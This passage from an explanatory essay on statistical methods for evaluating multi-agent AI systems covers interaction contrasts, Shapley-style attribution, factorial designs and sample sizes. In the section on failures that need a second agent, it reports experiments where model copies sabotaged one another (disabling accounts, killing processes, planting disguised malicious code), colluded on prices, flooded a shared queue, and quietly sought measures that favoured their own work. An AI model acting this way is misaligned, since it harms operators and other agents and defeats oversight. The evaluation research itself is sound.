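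Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial solutions. Each of 11 models played every type of puzzle 50 times in each arrangement. A pair could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. The lone agent could review its answer once so that it, like the pair, had a second look.

On average, pairs of the same model scored about 28% lower than one agent working alone. Weaker models lost more, around half of their score in the worst cases. For every model, the drop was largest on spatial puzzles, smaller on questions about relationships such as family trees, and smallest on constraint puzzles, where two strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did slightly better in pairs than alone.

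Unlike the lone agent, the pair has to merge two partial descriptions and has to do so by conversation. Sun and colleagues separated these two effects with a second baseline, a lone agent that received both halves in the form the pair had received them. This agent kept 93% to 99% of the score it got with the whole puzzle, so merging the halves lowered the score only slightly. The other 80% to 86% of the loss appeared when the halves were divided between two agents, which justifies attributing that share to the conversation.

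In failed conversations, agents often stated facts that were in neither agent's half of the information, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. In one maze, an agent swapped rows and columns when it described its own walls, and its partner never questioned the list. When agents were told to cite their sources, ask questions, write out the combined facts and recompute the answer, they recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval 24% to 52%). A good part of the loss therefore came from how these pairs talked rather than from pairing itself.

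Sun and colleagues picked puzzles that a lone agent should nearly always solve. This makes the loss easy to interpret but leaves a pair almost no room to do better. We can conclude little from the result about hard tasks that a lone agent often fails.

Their results for pairs of different models also depend heavily on whether the baseline is the average member or the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352. Together they scored 0.731, which is 12 points above the midpoint and 14 points below Sonnet's score. The main text describes the individual scores as those of two copies of the model working as a pair, but the appendix describes them as those of one agent with the whole puzzle. If the main text is right, the 14-point drop comes from replacing one Sonnet in a pair with a nano, but if the appendix is right, it also includes the effect of having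 a partner at all.

Anthropic compared groups of agents with a single agent that had all the facts, and the groups did worse. In the tasks, which psychologists call hidden profiles, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents know favour the wrong option, and the facts needed to choose correctly are each known to only one agent. The single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%, over 400 runs per model.

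Most of these groups did much worse than the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin. The task itself could explain this, because it is built so that an agent who relies on the common facts will pick the wrong option. Without discussion, the four agents might well have voted wrongly almost every time, in which case even a group that was right 36% of the time gained something by talking. Anthropic gives no figure for a vote without discussion, so we know how far the groups fell short of perfect sharing but not whether discussion helped or hurt.

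### Failures that need a second agent

These comparisons all require that a lone agent can fail in the same way as a group. On what we might call the holistic view, they therefore miss the most important failures, such as collusion and sabotage of a colleague, which take more than one agent. The holist concludes that evaluators should study the group as a unit and stop trying to derive its failures from its members' separate records.

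The best evidence for this view is an experiment on conflicting goals. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and asked each to rewrite the program on it in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

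Each model had 120 four-hour runs, and the endings varied by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after agents had worked out that their instructions conflicted. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end. Each agent had received an ordinary request that would have been harmless if no other agents had been on the server.

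Collusion is also a failure that only groups can have. In another experiment, three to eight agents sold identical goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Interaction statistics have little to add here. Suppose two agents collude in 30% of runs. Neither can collude alone, and nobody colludes when both are absent, so the contrast is

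30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 30 percentage points

which is just the failure rate. The multiplicative expectation would be 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which has no value, and the log-odds scale fails for the same reason. The holist is right about this. Once the baseline is zero by definition, every occurrence counts as interaction, and the evaluator may as well report the rate and the number of runs.

An agent can't collude alone, so collusion has no solo baseline, but an evaluator can still compare groups with other groups. Suppose pairs of sellers collude in 5% of runs with no private channel and a mild instruction about profit, 20% with the channel added, 25% with a stronger instruction instead, and 70% with both. Closing the channel would then reduce collusion by 45 points under the strong instruction but only 15 under the mild one. The interaction contrast is the difference between these effects, 70 − 20 − 25 +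 5 = 30 points. Anthropic's pricing experiment is a simple comparison between groups, and it suggests that removing the private channel isn't enough to stop agents from keeping prices up.

The baseline of zero also depends on how the evaluator describes the failure. If she describes it as "disables an account without permission in order to finish a task" rather than "sabotages another agent", a lone agent can fail too. To test for this, she could put one agent on the server with a simple script that keeps restoring the old program, and make the script look like a colleague's work.

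Say that a lone agent disables the script's account in 40% of runs, and that somebody disables an account in 90% of the runs with three agents. (These numbers are invented too.) If each of the three did so independently at the same rate as before, at least one would do it in

1 − 0.6³ = 78% of runs

Only the remaining 12 points would need an explanation such as retaliation. The three agents would still be dangerous together, but a test of one agent would reveal most of the danger. If the lone agent had disabled the account in 2% of runs, the prediction for three would be about 6%, and nearly all of the 90% would come from the agents' reactions to one another. The case for the holistic view would then be much stronger. Anthropic reports no run with a single agent and a scripted rival, so its experiment can't distinguish between these two cases.

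One practical option is to test a single agent among scripted colleagues. In Anthropic's test of gullibility, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Because the scouts never reacted to the agent, the results show how it handles bad information without feedback from the group.

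A script would also help with failures caused by crowding. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and began sending requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An agent alone on the queue would have had no reason to do this, so an ordinary solo test might miss it. A solo test in which a script kept the queue busy could reveal the behavior. The evaluator could then multiply the agent's request rate by the number of agents and compare the result with the queue's capacity.

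The holistic view may still be right about what to test. A script includes only the moves its author thought of, and an evaluator who had never watched three agents fight over a server might not think to script that conflict. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled it by holding a contest between their programs, and the agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral while favouring its own program. Such behaviour is hard to anticipate, so evaluators need to run the whole group to discover it. They can then use solo tests to find out how much of it the agents brought with them.

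### Can single agents predict the group?

Erisken and colleagues conclude that a group's moral reasoning is not directly predictable from isolated agents. They tested whether solo and group answers have the same distribution, which is a different question. If discussion always moved an answer one step further in the direction the agent already leaned, the distributions would differ, but anyone who knew the rule could predict the group's answers from the solo ones. Some groups gave more answers at the extreme ends of the scale than their members did alone, which hints at such a pattern, but Erisken and colleagues didn't try to fit a rule and use it to predict new groups.

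Kim and colleagues used a regression to predict performance from each model's solo score on the task and from measures such as the number of tools and the type of team. It picked the best system for 87% of configurations left out of the fit. After they accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the solo score was one of only two predictors that remained significant. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Across two benchmarks, this rule matched the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

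The regression was much better at ranking systems than at predicting their success rates. It explained only 37% of the variation in success rates in cross-validation, and it predicted them poorly on a benchmark that wasn't in the data used to fit it. Its rankings were sometimes wrong too. For three newer models, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best on a web-browsing benchmark, but another type of team did better each time. It predicted that the GPT-5.2 hybrid team would succeed on 56% of tasks, but the team succeeded on 39%.

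Sun and colleagues got a similar result when they used a regression to predict their tax. It did fairly well on types of puzzle it wasn't fitted to, with a rank correlation of 0.76. On a model it wasn't fitted to, it ordered the values correctly but got their size wrong. Most of its inputs were features of the pair's own conversation, such as its length and how often the agents expressed agreement, so an evaluator would have to run the pair first. The regression is therefore useful for diagnosing a group, but it doesn't show that solo tests could have predicted the tax. The steady fall in the tax as models become more capable is better evidence that they could.

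The hidden-profile results are harder to predict from single agents. Every model scored near 100% when given all the facts, but their groups scored anywhere from 17% to 85%. Solo scores that are nearly the same for every model can't be used to predict which group will do well. The evaluator needs a solo test that models sometimes fail and that draws on the skill the group requires. Handling an unreliable scout might be one, since Mythos 5 did best on both tests. But this is weak evidence, because there are so few models and newer models tend to improve on many tests at once. Anthropic also points out that the two tasks make opposite demands, since resisting a liar takes suspicion, while solving a hidden profile means believing a single colleague against an apparent consensus.

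A solo score on the same task can help rank teams, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular team will fail. The claim that group failures "cannot be predicted" from single agents is therefore too strong, at least for ordinary task failures. We don't yet know whether it holds for sabotage and collusion, because these studies didn't include the solo tests that could have predicted them.

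### One incident has no baseline

Incidents involving several agents also happen outside experiments. Anthropic based its conflicting-goals experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Such a case proves that the failure can happen, which matters a lot if someone had assumed it couldn't, but we can't use it to measure how much the group contributed to the failure.

A single incident doesn't tell us the failure rate. The same event could come from a system that fails in one run out of ten or one in ten million, and the uneventful runs rarely get written up. Even with a full count of runs, we would still need to know what a lone agent would have done with the same task, permissions and model version. An agent with too much access may delete a database whether or not it works with other agents. People also tend to hear about incidents because they went badly, so a collection of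 incidents will overstate the failure rate of groups. Comparing it with routine solo tests would make nearly any group look dangerous.

Investigators can sometimes trace the cause of a single event from the logs, for example if one agent's message contained the command that another agent ran. This is good evidence that the agents interacted on that occasion, but it doesn't show how often a lone agent would have run the same command. Anthropic's 120 runs per model make it possible to calculate a failure rate, which the original incident alone did not. Another 120 runs with one agent and a scripted rival would provide the solo baseline.

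## Interactions among three or more agents

The interaction contrast covers two changes at a time. Many groups have more than two agents, and some failures may occur only when three agents are weak at once, so an evaluator who compares only pairs could miss those failures.

Suppose the company adds a testing agent after the reviewer, so that a faulty change gets through only if the tester misses it too. A strong tester misses half of the faults that reach it. A weak one misses them all, which leaves the failure rates where they were without a tester:

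| | Both strong | Only coder weak | Only reviewer weak | Both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tester | 1% | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| Weak tester | 2% | 6% | 8% | 24% |

The coder-reviewer contrast is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 points with a strong tester and 12 points with a weak one. The difference between them, 6 points, is the three-way interaction. Written out in full, it is

24 − 12 − 6 − 8 + 3 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 6

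In words, take the rate with all three agents weak, subtract the three rates with two weak, add the three rates with one weak, and subtract the rate with none. The same pattern works for a set S of any size:

a(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × y(T)

Here y(T) is the failure rate when exactly the agents in T are weak, and |T| is the number of agents in T. Game theorists call a(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call the same calculation the Möbius transform. The dividend a(S) is the part of the failure rate that belongs to S and to no smaller set, so the dividends add up to the failure rate. The weak trio's 24% is the sum of 1 percentage point for the baseline; 2, 3 and 1 for the coder, reviewer and tester; 6, 2 and 3 for the pairs; and 6 for the trio.

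A three-way term can be nonzero even when every pair term is zero, as Poelwijk and colleagues point out. If any of three reviewers can block a change, and a bad reviewer misses everything, the group fails only when all three are bad. Every pair term is then zero, and the three-way term accounts for all the failures.

### A majority vote without communication

Suppose three agents answer each question separately and the majority decides. A good agent is always right and a bad one is always wrong in the same way, so the group fails if two or more are bad. Scoring failure as 1 and success as 0, the terms are

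any pair: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

all three: 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) + (0 + 0 + 0) − 0 = −2

The three pair terms add up to 3, but the group can fail only once on each question, so the three-way term must reduce the total to 1.

These agents never exchange a message, so the composition rule alone creates the interactions. They also appear with less extreme agents. If agents err independently, with good ones wrong 10% of the time and bad ones 50%, the group fails 2.8% of the time with no bad agents, 10% with one, 30% with two and 50% with three. Each pair term is 30 − 10 − 10 + 2.8 = 12.8 points, and the three-way term is −12.8.

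As with the coder and reviewer, a factorial interaction doesn't prove that agents influence one another, even if many runs confirm it. Task-by-task solo predictions can serve as the baseline for these terms too. If the joint runs gave a pair term of 20 points and the solo predictions gave 12.8, only the remaining 7.2 points would need another explanation, such as influence.

### Three definitions that can disagree about the sign

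The dividend for a pair depends on the ensemble the evaluator starts from, which in the vote is three good agents. If the third agent is already bad, the contrast for the other two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because making either of them bad is enough to make the vote fail and making the second bad adds nothing. Averaging the contrast over both states of the third agent gives zero.

Poelwijk and colleagues call this average "background-averaged epistasis". They illustrate it with three mutations, two in a protein and one in its binding partner. The contrast between the two protein mutations was −0.70 kilocalories per mole with the original partner and +0.96 with the mutated one, which averages to +0.13. Lower energy means tighter binding, so the protein with both mutations binds the original partner more tightly than the mutations' separate effects predict, but binds slightly less tightly than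 predicted when averaged over both partners.

The Walsh-Hadamard transform calculates the averaged terms for every set of agents at once. Apart from constant factors, these terms are the coefficients of a regression that codes each agent as −1 or +1 and includes every interaction.

A third definition, the Shapley interaction index, also averages over backgrounds but weights them differently. If agents turn bad one at a time in random order, with the pair of interest treated as a single agent, the index is the pair's average contrast when its turn comes. Each possible number of other bad agents therefore gets the same total weight, whereas background averaging weights every combination of them equally.

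With three agents the two averages agree, but with five they can differ. Suppose a group of five needs at least four good agents, so it fails if two or more are bad. For any pair, the contrast depends on the other three:

| Other agents that are bad | Combinations | Contrast for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dividend is the contrast in the first row, +1. The background average is (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. The Shapley index averages the four rows equally and gives (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0. All three are correct calculations from the same data, yet one is positive, one is negative and one is zero. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) discusses votes of this kind, for which the pairwise Shapley index is zero while the sign of the background average depends on how many votes the rule requires.

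The signs differ because the averages mix larger interactions into the pair term. According to a formula in *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), the Shapley index for a pair is the pair's own dividend plus half of every three-way dividend that includes it, a third of every four-way one, and so on. Background averaging weights the three-, four- and five-way dividends by a half, a quarter and an eighth. In the three-agent vote, both methods give 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0.

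The dividend suits a company that runs a strong ensemble and wants to know what happens if one or two members get worse. For studying how two agents combine across many ensembles, the background average is more suitable, and Poelwijk and colleagues consider it the most informative for that purpose. But they warn that most possible variants of a protein don't work, so an average over all of them may mean little. Averaging over groups of agents has the same problem if it includes groups nobody would deploy.

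The Shapley index belongs to a family of methods for sharing out credit, but its terms don't add up to the total being shared, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. In the three-agent vote it gives 0 to every pair and −2 to the trio, which they find unintuitive. Their alternative gives each pair 1/3, which adds up to 1, but *High Dimensional Model Explanations* objects that this hides the sign of the interaction. Tsai and colleagues explain that new indices keep being proposed because the usual requirements for fair credit determine a unique answer for individual players but not for pairs, so each proposal has to add a requirement of its own.

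### When adding a component hurts

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to a single agent: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiment ran each combination with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. Liu scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, and repeated some combinations with ten random seeds. Over those seeds, the agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five averaged 0.177. In the subtitle, Liu describes the result as "cross-component interference".

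However, a model with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding the ten pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7% but made predictions worse. When Liu predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the main-effects model explained 87.2% of the variation and the pairwise model 74.8%.

The two findings are compatible because Liu counts any drop in the score after adding a component as interference, and a component can lower the score without interacting with any other. If planning instructions lowered the score by 0.03 in every combination, perhaps by distracting the model, adding them would always hurt and every interaction contrast would be zero. Liu concludes that the interference is mostly additive, so the subtitle mainly describes harmful main effects.

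But the 91.6% is weaker evidence about the other components than it seems, because tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation. Its effect is large partly because the tool instructions also tell the agent how to submit an answer. Agents with tools averaged 0.204, compared with 0.043 for agents without them. Among the 16 combinations with tools, the main effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variation. The rest is interaction or noise, and noise could account for most of it. Those 16 scores, all from one seed, have a standard deviation of 0.040, and the score of a given combination varied about as much across seeds, with standard deviations between 0.027 and 0.049.

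Noise also makes Liu's test for submodularity, or diminishing returns, hard to interpret. Under submodularity, a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In 183 of 325 comparisons (56%), the component added more to the larger set. But if each component had a constant effect, the two true gains would be equal, and noise would make the larger set's gain appear higher about half the time. Liu's 95% interval of 43% to 66% includes 50%, and Liu accepts that the count alone proves nothing. Liu relies instead on the ratio between the gains, which had a median of 0.52 rather than 1. This is also weak evidence, because the ratio of two independently noisy gains tends to have a median below 1 even when the true gains are equal.

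In the largest violations, a component usually changed from harmful to helpful, which would be a crossover. Structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 when Liu added it to tools, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when planning and reflection were also present. These scores each come from a single seed. The combination that scored 0.254 averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, so most of the improvement would disappear unless the 0.160 was also too high.

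The largest interaction Liu reports is a three-way one between tools, structured reasoning and reflection, with a dividend of about +0.175 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.352). Liu calls it exploratory, and there are good reasons for caution beyond the usual risk of picking the largest of many results. The dividend is calculated starting from an agent with no components. The same calculation gives +0.163 starting from an agent with planning, −0.003 with memory and +0.057 with both, so the average across the four starting points is about +0.10. Among agents with tools, the contrast between structured reasoning and reflection also fell from 0.126 in the original run to 0.045 over ten seeds. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the three-way term was only +0.01.

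Liu also warns developers against adding components one at a time and stopping when no further addition helps. Liu writes that on GSM8K this method would stop at tools alone (22% correct) and miss the best combination (43%). But Liu's table gives 33% for tools and reflection, so the method would have continued, and adding structured reasoning next gives the 43%.

The full table can't be used to check whether the interactions differ on a log scale, because the agent with planning and memory scored 0.000, and zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to every score makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the constant. With 0.001 added, planning and memory together score about 6% of what multiplying their separate effects predicts, and with 0.01 added they score about 34%. An evaluator could still compare the original and log scales among the 16 combinations with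 tools, where the lowest score is 0.142.

Liu's five components are all instructions in one agent's prompt, so the results can't show how agents affect one another. The same arithmetic applies to groups of agents, though. An added agent can lower performance in every combination without interacting with the others, and one dominant factor can make a main-effects model seem to fit the remaining factors better than it does.

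In *EO-Agents*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) used separate agents as factors. A filter agent screens pairs of NASA datasets, a generator proposes a research hypothesis for each pair, and a judge scores the hypotheses. Each agent could use GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, giving eight combinations. The judge's model accounted for about 25% of the variation in importance scores, and the filter's and generator's models for less than 2%. Because the judge produces the scores, its large effect may mean only that one model gives higher scores than the other. Evaluators who use agents as factors need outcome scores that don't come from any of those agents.

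### Sharing the blame for a joint failure

After a group of agents fails, developers usually want to know which agent or step caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the task to find out. It keeps some steps as they happened, lets the agent redo the others, and counts how often the run still fails.

Shah tested the method on a simulated run with a known cause. The run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a further step is irrelevant. Shah's figures imply that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redoes it:

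| Steps kept as they happened | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Only one | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Redoing one step while keeping the other lowers the failure rate by 70 points. Crediting each step with 70 points would total 140, but the two steps together account for only 100 − 9 = 91. Compared with redoing both steps, keeping one raises the rate by only 21 points, and crediting each step with 21 would total 42. The Shapley value averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added, which gives each step (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points, for a total of 91. Shah's program used random samples to estimate 44 and 45 points for these two steps and about zero for the irrelevant step.

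Each step has a dividend of 21 points, and the pair has a dividend of 100 − 30 − 30 + 9 = 49 points, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two steps. The split is equal because the Shapley value gives interchangeable players equal shares, not because Shah's program discovered it in the run. A developer who can fix only one step would learn more from the 70 points by which redoing either step reduces the failure rate.

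Leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time, fails to assign credit or blame when agents duplicate each other's work. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so leave-one-out gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3. Similarly, if each of three agents would have leaked a password on its own, leave-one-out assigns no blame to any of them. The zeros correctly show that removing one agent would not prevent the leak, but they could lead a developer to think that all three are safe.

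Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of agents: 7 subsets for three agents, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. The results can also be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade answers three times at its lowest randomness setting, and on 22% of the grading criteria, its grades for at least one subset differed between runs. Their method avoids reruns by having a language model infer from a single log which agent's content later agents used. On medical questions with three agents, it used 86% fewer calls than the full calculation and ranked the agents similarly (rank correlation 0.81).

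However, an agent that contributes little can still do a lot of harm. In one workflow that Jiang and colleagues tested, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, so it received a very low contribution score. When they deliberately disrupted that agent, the system's performance dropped sharply.

Sampling is another way to reduce the computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) attributed simulated events such as market crashes to the agents' individual actions. Four agents acting over five steps produce 20 actions and more than a million subsets of them, but 1,000 random samples usually came very close to the exact values. To "remove" an action, they replaced it with one that experts had marked as safe, so the attributions also depend on which actions the experts chose. Attributions to whole agents depend on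 a similar choice, because replacing an agent with a stronger model can give a different answer from removing it.

### Running only some of the combinations

Ten agents with two possible models each make 1,024 combinations. A fractional factorial design runs only a carefully chosen subset, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to the design and training of small language models: an attention gate (G), an optimiser called Muon (M), extra normalisation (S), expert layers (E) and a hybrid memory design (H). Each change was either on (coded +1) or off (coded −1), and Sengupta ran only the 16 of the 32 combinations in which the five codes multiply to +1. In all of those runs, G × M equals S × E × H, so the gate-optimiser interaction is aliased with the three-way interaction among the other changes, meaning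 that the runs cannot distinguish the two.

Every pairwise interaction in this design is aliased with a three-way interaction, and every main effect with a four-way one. No main effect or pairwise interaction is aliased with another, so the design has resolution V. *ENACT*, a trial of feedback to 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff, tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) explains that three-way interactions in ENACT were aliased with other three-way interactions, so the analysis included only half of them.

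Separating aliased effects requires running more combinations of switches, not repeating the same ones. Sengupta measured the gate-optimiser contrast with two random seeds and got 0.0108 and 0.0124 nats, the unit of the models' prediction error. These results are good evidence of an effect, but it could come from the pair, from the other three switches, or from both. A contrast near zero could also result from two large effects with opposite signs.

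(The gate also shows how much the starting point matters. Adding it to the model with everything else off reduced the error by 0.019 nats, but across the 16 combinations its average effect was close to zero.)

The assumption that higher-order interactions tend to be small is a bad one for agents that vote. With −1/+1 coding, a three-agent majority vote has coefficients of ¼ for each agent, 0 for each pair and −¼ for the trio, so the three-way interaction is as large in magnitude as any main effect. Researchers usually justify accepting aliases with this assumption, and *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes it as common when they know little in advance.

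Suppose an evaluator tests only half of the combinations of good and bad agents in a group of three: all three bad, and each one bad alone. The group fails when all three are bad and succeeds in the other tests. She can't tell whether the group fails whenever at least two agents are bad or only when all three are, because she never tested it with exactly two bad agents.

With five voters, a resolution V design still confounds pair interactions with three-way interactions. If an experimenter runs only the 16 combinations with an odd number of bad agents, every pair appears to have an average interaction contrast of −25 percentage points, while the 16 with an even number give +25. The average contrast over all 32 combinations is zero, so the apparent pair interactions come entirely from three-way ones.

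Fractional designs also save less work than they seem to. With the same total number of runs, a half-fraction puts twice as many runs in each cell as the full design. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites a proof by Pashley and Bind that the two designs are equally precise if every effect is the same for every unit. A fraction therefore mainly saves the trouble of setting up combinations. That matters in a hospital, but it matters less for agents, because changing an agent's model often takes one line of configuration. An evaluator with 3,200 runs for five agents would usually do better to put 100 in each of the 32 cells than 200 in each of 16.

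## How many runs an interaction test needs

Every cell adds noise to the interaction contrast. With n independent runs, a cell whose true failure rate is p gives an estimate with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The contrast adds two of these estimates and subtracts the other two, but all four variances add up, because an error in a subtracted rate moves the contrast as far as an error in an added one:

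variance of the contrast = V/n, where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells

For the coder-reviewer rates of 2%, 6%, 8% and 24%, V is 0.0196 + 0.0564 + 0.0736 + 0.1824 = 0.332. With 250 runs per cell, the standard error is √(0.332/250), or 3.6 percentage points.

Power is the chance that a test detects an interaction of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true contrast δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four estimates in five get that far. Solving for n gives

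n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² = 7.85 × V/δ²

For the 12-point excess, n is 7.85 × 0.332/0.12², or about 180 runs per cell. If the weak pair failed in 15% of runs, the excess would be 3 points. V would fall slightly, to 0.277, but n would rise to about 2,400.

The multiplicative view needs a different variance. The log of an estimated failure rate has a variance of roughly (1 − p)/(np), which is very large when failures are rare. Suppose the weak pair fails 1.5 times as often as the multiplicative expectation, so in 36% of runs instead of 24%. The four values of (1 − p)/p are 49, 15.7, 11.5 and 1.8, which add up to 77.9. The log of 1.5 is 0.405, so

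n = 7.85 × 77.9/0.405² ≈ 3,700 runs per cell

The strong pair accounts for 49 of the 77.9 because it fails only 2% of the time, so even 3,700 runs produce only about 74 failures. The same four rates have an additive contrast of 24 points, which could be detected with about 50 runs per cell. A sample that is large enough to test one definition of interaction can therefore be far too small to test another.

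Giving some cells more runs than others helps a little, but the two scales need opposite allocations. For the original rates, the best allocation for a test in percentage points puts 40% of the runs in the weak pair's cell and 13% in the strong pair's, which saves about 13% of the runs. The best allocation for the log-scale test puts 9% in the weak pair's cell and 45% in the strong pair's, which saves about 21%. Anyone who wants to report both scales may as well give every cell the same number of runs.

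### Four times, sixteen times or fewer

The statistician Andrew Gelman gave a rule of thumb in the title of a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. It compares an interaction with a main effect in the same experiment. Suppose the experiment splits N runs equally among four cells, and results have the same standard deviation σ in each cell. A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the difference between two differences, which use four averages of N/4 runs, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

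Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. As Gelman points out, the significant estimates from such an experiment average more than three times the true interaction.

The rule depends on what "half as large" means. In a 2023 post explaining the rule, Gelman works through three cases, to which the last row adds the coder's effect with a strong and a weak reviewer:

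| Effect at each level of the other factor | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| 4 and 16 | 10 | 12 | 2.8 times |

Gelman had psychology and medicine in mind, where a treatment often has a fairly stable effect that varies somewhat between groups. Two weaknesses that multiply each other don't fit that description. Detecting the coder's main effect takes about 65 runs per cell, and detecting the interaction takes about 180. The effect of a weak coder *with a strong reviewer* is only 4 points and takes about 370 runs in each of two cells to detect, so the interaction here is easier to detect than one of the simple effects it is calculated from.

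*Interaction analyses* (2019), a web guide, gives a second rule: four times the sample for an interaction half the size of the main effect, and sixteen times for one a quarter of the size. This agrees with the first rule once both express effect sizes in the same units. The guide measures effects as correlations, which, like the coefficients from −1/+1 coding, have about the same standard error for interactions as for main effects. It is safest to plan from the four expected failure rates, because they don't change with the coding.

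Researchers sometimes avoid the large sample by testing each simple effect separately and treating a difference in significance as an interaction. If a weak coder adds 10 points with one reviewer (p = 0.03) and 7 points with another (p = 0.12), the two effects differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of about 6. That is too little evidence to conclude that the coder matters only with the first reviewer. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

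### Cells with few failures or none

The sample-size formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends error bars based on this theorem for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that such error bars are too narrow for evaluations with few questions. In its simulations, with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 95% intervals based on the theorem and computed from 100 questions contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

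Rare failures make this worse. At a true failure rate of 2%, the normal interval from 250 runs contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mostly because a cell with one or two failures gives an interval that is too low and too narrow.

If a cell has no failures at all, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of 3/n. A true rate of p produces no failures in n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 40 runs without a failure, the true rate could easily be as high as 7.5%. Two-sided 95% intervals go slightly higher:

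| Method, for 0 failures in 40 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 8.8% |
| Wilson score | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian method also extends easily to four cells. The evaluator draws a failure rate for each cell from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + successes, computes the contrast, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the cells have 0, 2, 3 and 10 failures in 40 runs each. The observed contrast is 12.5 points, and the middle 95% of the simulated contrasts runs from roughly −6 to +30, a wide but usable interval.

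On the log scale, the same data give no usable estimate. The interaction ratio is the weak pair's failure rate times the strong pair's, divided by the product of the two mixed pairs' rates, so it is zero when the strong pair has no failures. If a mixed pair had been the one with no failures, the ratio would have been infinite. The data set an upper bound on the strong pair's failure rate but no lower bound above zero, so they set no lower bound above zero on the ratio either.

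A Bayesian analysis still gives an interval for the ratio, but the lower end depends mainly on the prior. Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, reduces the upper end of the strong pair's interval from 8.6% to about 6% but cuts the lower end about fiftyfold, from 0.06% to 0.001%.

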